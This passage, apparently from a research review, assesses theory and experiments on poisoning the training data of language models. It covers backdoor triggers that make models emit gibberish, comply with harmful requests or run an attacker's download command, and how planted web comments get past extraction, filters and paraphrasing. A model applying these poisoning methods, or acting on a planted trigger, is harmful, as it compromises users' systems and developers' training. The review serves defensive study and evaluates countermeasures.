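| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 3 |
| 33% | 0.97 | 33 |

Allouah and colleagues also proved that gradient descent with a robust replacement for the average achieves an error of this size, up to a constant factor. The replacements they know of tolerate somewhat fewer attackers than the theorem allows. A similar guarantee covers losses with many local minima, but it ensures only that the honest users' gradient becomes small.

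This supports the thesis's emphasis on heterogeneity. In one experiment, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest users pictures of a single digit and tried four robust methods, all of which failed once more than a quarter of the users were malicious. When B = 10, no guarantee is possible if about 1% of users are malicious. But B would have to be about 32 for one malicious user in 1,000 to have that effect, and the guarantees hold when the share of malicious users is below the threshold for a given B.

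The formulas do not contain d, but G could grow with d if small disagreements add up over many parameters. These experiments used small regression models, and the theorem does not give values of G and B for a language model.

### Planted data instead of malicious gradients

The basic impossibility argument still holds if attackers can only plant data, because the malicious user in that argument only sends what an honest user might have sent. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that planted data alone can force an error proportional to (f/N) · ζ²/μ, where ζ² is an upper bound on the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean. A defence designed to withstand arbitrary gradients achieves the same order of error, so no defence designed only for planted data can do substantially better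 in the worst case.

The 2022 equivalence theorem is stronger, and states that planted data can reproduce the result of a particular gradient attack. In its setting, each user's personal model pulls a shared model towards itself. If a user supplies enough data, the system learns the personal model that fits that data. An attacker can therefore work out which personal model would pull the shared model in the desired direction, and supply data consistent with it. The proof requires convex losses and an attack whose gradients settle to a fixed value.

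Farhadkhani and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ten honest users, each with 6,000 pictures. An attacker with 2,000 planted pictures took over the shared model when each user's pull on it grew with distance. Capping the pull stopped the gradient version of the attack.

The paper explains that the proof does not cover deep neural networks, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network does. A user's data therefore don't determine a single set of parameters. The argument does apply to the last layer of a network if the developer keeps the other layers fixed.

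Later experiments partly extended the equivalence to whole networks. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) trained small networks to sort pictures into ten classes and searched for images whose gradients imitated a malicious gradient. When 1% of the images were poisoned, three of four runs collapsed with the simplest training method. None collapsed with Adam, the kind developers usually use for transformers. The best accuracy was 67.1% without an attack, about 66% with 1% poison and between 61% and 63% with 20%. The malicious gradients themselves reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing, under both methods.

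The attacker in these experiments could see the network's parameters and make new images at every training step. People who plant text on websites before a developer collects it can do neither, so these results are weak evidence of how much they could achieve.

Boudou and colleagues found another difference between planted data and arbitrary gradients. They measured instability, meaning how much a change to one honest example can alter the trained model, which affects how well the model handles new data. With SMEA as the defence and a convex loss, planted data add an instability proportional to f/(N − f), where f of the N users are malicious. When at least a third of users are malicious, arbitrary gradients can add a larger instability, proportional to √(f/(N − 2f)). If 40 of 100 users are malicious, these expressions are 0.67 and 1.41.

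The gap arises because attackers who send gradients can react to what they observe during training, while planted data stay fixed. In simulations with 15 users, the gap persisted when fewer than a third were malicious, but Boudou and colleagues could not prove how large it is in that range. The share of attackers on the web would probably also be below a third.

### When honest users are wrong

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this threat model is still too optimistic. It treats the honest users' average as the right answer, but honest people also write hate speech and repeat falsehoods, sometimes because a disinformation campaign has persuaded them. Imitating what most people write also neglects "mute news", the authors' term for important subjects that receive too little attention. They cite evidence that Chinese disinformation mostly tries to distract the public from controversial topics.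 They also warn that text generators make fake accounts so easy to create that malicious users may soon outnumber honest ones.

If malicious users outnumbered honest ones, no method that relies only on the users' vectors could give a useful guarantee. Falsehoods from honest people are a different problem that is sometimes easier to solve. In their 2024 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues also studied users who each have a few corrupted examples among many good ones. The error this causes depends on how much each user's own data vary and does not grow with the differences between users.

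That result doesn't help when most honest users believe a rumour, because even a perfect estimate of their average would reflect the rumour. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore want people to decide together which texts deserve repeating before developers train on them.

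## What happens when large models are poisoned in experiments?

A few hundred planted documents can give a language model a backdoor, and the number needed hardly changes as the model and its training data grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The models were normally trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Some of the smaller models were trained on half or twice the normal amount.

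Souly and colleagues tried to make models write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, then measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 means noticeable gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size ended with a rise above 200, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

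In a separate test, the trigger made a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. When training continued on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and they saw the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

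### Why averaging does not dilute a backdoor

These experiments do not test the averaging theorem, which permits almost no error at such tiny shares. Suppose the share of poisoned tokens stands for the share of malicious users, and Δ² = d, as the thesis assumes. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, and the training data about 20d, so the poisoned share is 21,000/d. The theorem then rules out only a squared error below

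(21,000/d)² · d / 2 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁸ / d

The bound falls from about 0.37 for the smallest model to 0.017 for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well at every size.

A tiny error in the average gradient can still create a backdoor because clean text never contains the trigger, so its gradients carry almost no information about what should follow the trigger. The poisoned documents have little weight in the average, but clean text does almost nothing to counteract them, so their effects add up over training. We would expect this from the linear regression example in the thesis.

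On this interpretation, the finding supports the thesis through memorisation, independently of the published bound. A model that can learn an obscure fact from a few hundred documents among billions of words can also learn a planted rule. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models also need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the extra clean text they are trained on. The experiments did not test either explanation directly.

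### A backdoor that survives further training

Gibberish does limited harm, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more dangerous behaviour in October 2026 and followed it through post-training. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. These are the percentages of prompts on which it issued the command at least once in 32 tries:

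| Parameters | Ordinary-looking file path as trigger | Rare string of characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 tries may make the attack look more reliable than it is. If the tries are independent, the 92.7% figure could result from a success rate of only about 8% per try. But a deployed agent handles many requests, and an attacker may need to succeed only once.

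The dose was also large, since 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that produced gibberish. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from one run, and another run with 20 times as much poison gave only 0.8%, so the experiment doesn't establish how few documents an agent backdoor needs. The planted command was a fixed string, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour that adapts to its surroundings would last as well.

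### From a web page to a training set

In all these experiments the researchers put the poison straight into the training data. An outsider's text would first have to get through the developer's collection and filtering. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated in July 2026 how often text in public comments would do so. They worked with stored copies of web pages and planted nothing on real sites. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% carried comments. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality:

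3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

By comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in the training collection whose filters Graf and colleagues used. The filters could barely tell malicious comments from honest ones, of which 7.2% survived. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the stored pages, because advertisements load separately when someone opens the page.

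The 0.13% figure is probably too high for real sites. It includes every page with comments, but in a larger sample only about 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account, and moderators delete some comments. The figure also applies to one openly published set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

Graf and colleagues use their estimate and the figure of 250 documents to calculate that an attacker would have to target between 100,000 and a million pages. But the two figures are for different kinds of poison, since the 250 documents contained gibberish and the comments that passed the filters were fluent questions and answers.

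Researchers trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included fluent text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, models of every size preferred the favoured company about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, about 40% of this shift remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest.

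### Damage to ordinary performance

Poison can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this in September 2026 with models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They added gibberish or unexpected French to the training data and compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching clean model. The relative increase followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

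increase ≈ C · ε^a

The exponent a was not a whole number, which is surprising because a simple argument gives a = 2. A small share ε of poison shifts the best parameters in proportion to ε. The loss on clean text is flat at its minimum, so this shift raises that loss in proportion to ε². The squared error in the averaging theorem also grows as the square of the malicious share when that share is small.

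A lower exponent a makes small amounts of poison more harmful relative to large ones. Cutting the poison to a hundredth would cut the damage to a ten-thousandth if a = 2, but only to a hundredth if a = 1 and to a tenth if a = ½.

Halder and colleagues attribute the lower exponent to heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. They solved a simplified regression problem exactly. For one degree of rarity, a = 1 when there are many examples per parameter, and a = ½ when there are only a few, because a single poisoned example can then outweigh the clean ones. This agrees with the thesis's claim that rare and varied data make a model vulnerable, but extending the explanation to language models requires assumptions they have not established.

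Both C and a were higher for larger models, which Halder and colleagues describe as greater sensitivity to poison. A higher C means more damage, but a higher a means that the damage shrinks faster as poison becomes rarer. The fitted curves for a small and a large model must therefore cross at some share of poison, below which the larger model would be damaged less. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than the backdoor studies did, and they warn that the law may not hold for very small ones.

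### Are larger models easier to poison?

The answer depends on which harm the researchers measured and what they held fixed:

| Study | Harm | Amount of poison | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Fixed number of documents | Little change |
| Hu and colleagues | Dangerous command after a trigger | Fixed share of the same amount of text | More successful attacks |
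| Graf and colleagues | Preference for one company | Fixed share of a growing amount of text | Less of the preference left after tuning |
| Halder and colleagues | Worse prediction of clean text | Varying share | Steeper rise in damage |

If the poisoned share of the training data stays fixed, a larger model trained on more data gets more poisoned documents. In the experiments on company preferences, the largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest at the same share. When that share was 0.001%, the preference before tuning rose by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest, as we would expect if the number of poisoned documents matters most.

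The studies by Graf and Hu conflict on what larger models retain after further training. This may be because later training never includes a backdoor's trigger and so has little effect on the backdoor, while a preference can appear in any ordinary answer, where later training can change it. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different kinds of poison and different training recipes. None of the models that the researchers trained from scratch had more than 13 billion parameters, so applying the results to the trillion-parameter models that the thesis discusses requires a long extrapolation.

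### Filters, rewriting and certified sources

If 250 documents are enough to poison a model, a filter has to be nearly perfect, because one that removes 90% of the poison still lets through 250 documents when an attacker plants 2,500. A filter also can't rely on strange formatting, since Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose worked far better than imitation conversations.

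Developers can make more use of information about where text comes from. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages that anyone can add to, and comparing copies of the same page over time. The averaging theorem does not cover such methods. Removing all comments would stop attackers from poisoning models through them, but Graf and colleagues did not measure how much this would reduce accuracy. Half of PaLM's training data came from social media conversations, so a model like it would lose much of its data if developers removed everything that strangers can post.

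Some developers have another model paraphrase web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' test, 65.3% of planted claims survived this rewriting, compared with 1.2% of gibberish and 6.7% of the trigger strings in a third kind of poison. Rewriting would therefore probably stop the gibberish attack but let most planted claims through. A trigger that looks like ordinary text, such as a file path, might survive more often than a rare string, though Graf and colleagues did not test one. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that poison in fine-tuning data could survive 11 data-level defences, including paraphrasing.

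Training only on licensed or certified text would prevent most strangers from contributing data, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that such text is scarce and that too little effort goes into certifying more. They propose certifying the people who supply data, which would make fake accounts much harder to create. If developers also recorded who wrote what, they could remove everything from a source that turned out to be malicious.

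Certification alone would not be enough. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and most developers would consider Wikipedia reputable. A single certified contributor could also write 250 documents, so developers would have to limit how much any one person can affect the model. Private training does this in principle, but under a guarantee like VaultGemma's, with ε = 2 for each sequence, 250 sequences could change the odds of a result by a factor of up to e⁵⁰⁰.

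### Testing and training after the poison

El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that hard-coded rules, fine-tuning and system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) are "far from providing security guarantees". The experiments support this claim. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so a poisoned model can pass them all. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks before post-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples.

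Later training removed most of the company preference from the larger models but left the agent backdoor in place. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't tell which of these outcomes to expect. Even without a guarantee of security, though, an attack may fail, and a large reduction in risk is worth having for many uses.

Developers can also limit what a poisoned model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend giving agents few permissions, screening their commands and requiring human approval for risky ones. These measures could protect a user's computer even if the model stayed insecure. The thesis does not rule this out, because it is only about the model. The measures would not stop a chatbot from giving biased advice.

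### Attackers' access to real systems

A common objection to poisoning research is that real attackers control very little data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data were public. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with the survey, the assumed attacker could alter 10–30% of the data, and in the other three, more than that.

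The objection was a good one against those papers, but the later experiments weaken it because they needed far smaller shares of poisoned data. Closed training data can also include public sources. Among survey respondents whose training data were inaccessible, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from them. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models made by others, so they could inherit a backdoor without anyone tampering with their own data. About a third of respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and the survey does not cover how the developers of the largest language models collect text.

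Grosse and colleagues cite earlier reports of poisoning in industry. When a deployed chatbot makes a false claim, it can be hard to establish that the claim came from training. If the chatbot searches the web, it may be repeating a page it has just retrieved, even though its training data were clean. Asking the same question with search switched off would help to tell whether search was the source. If the chatbot still made the claim, it probably came from training, but an investigator would still have to find out whether someone had planted it to influence the model or had made a mistake.
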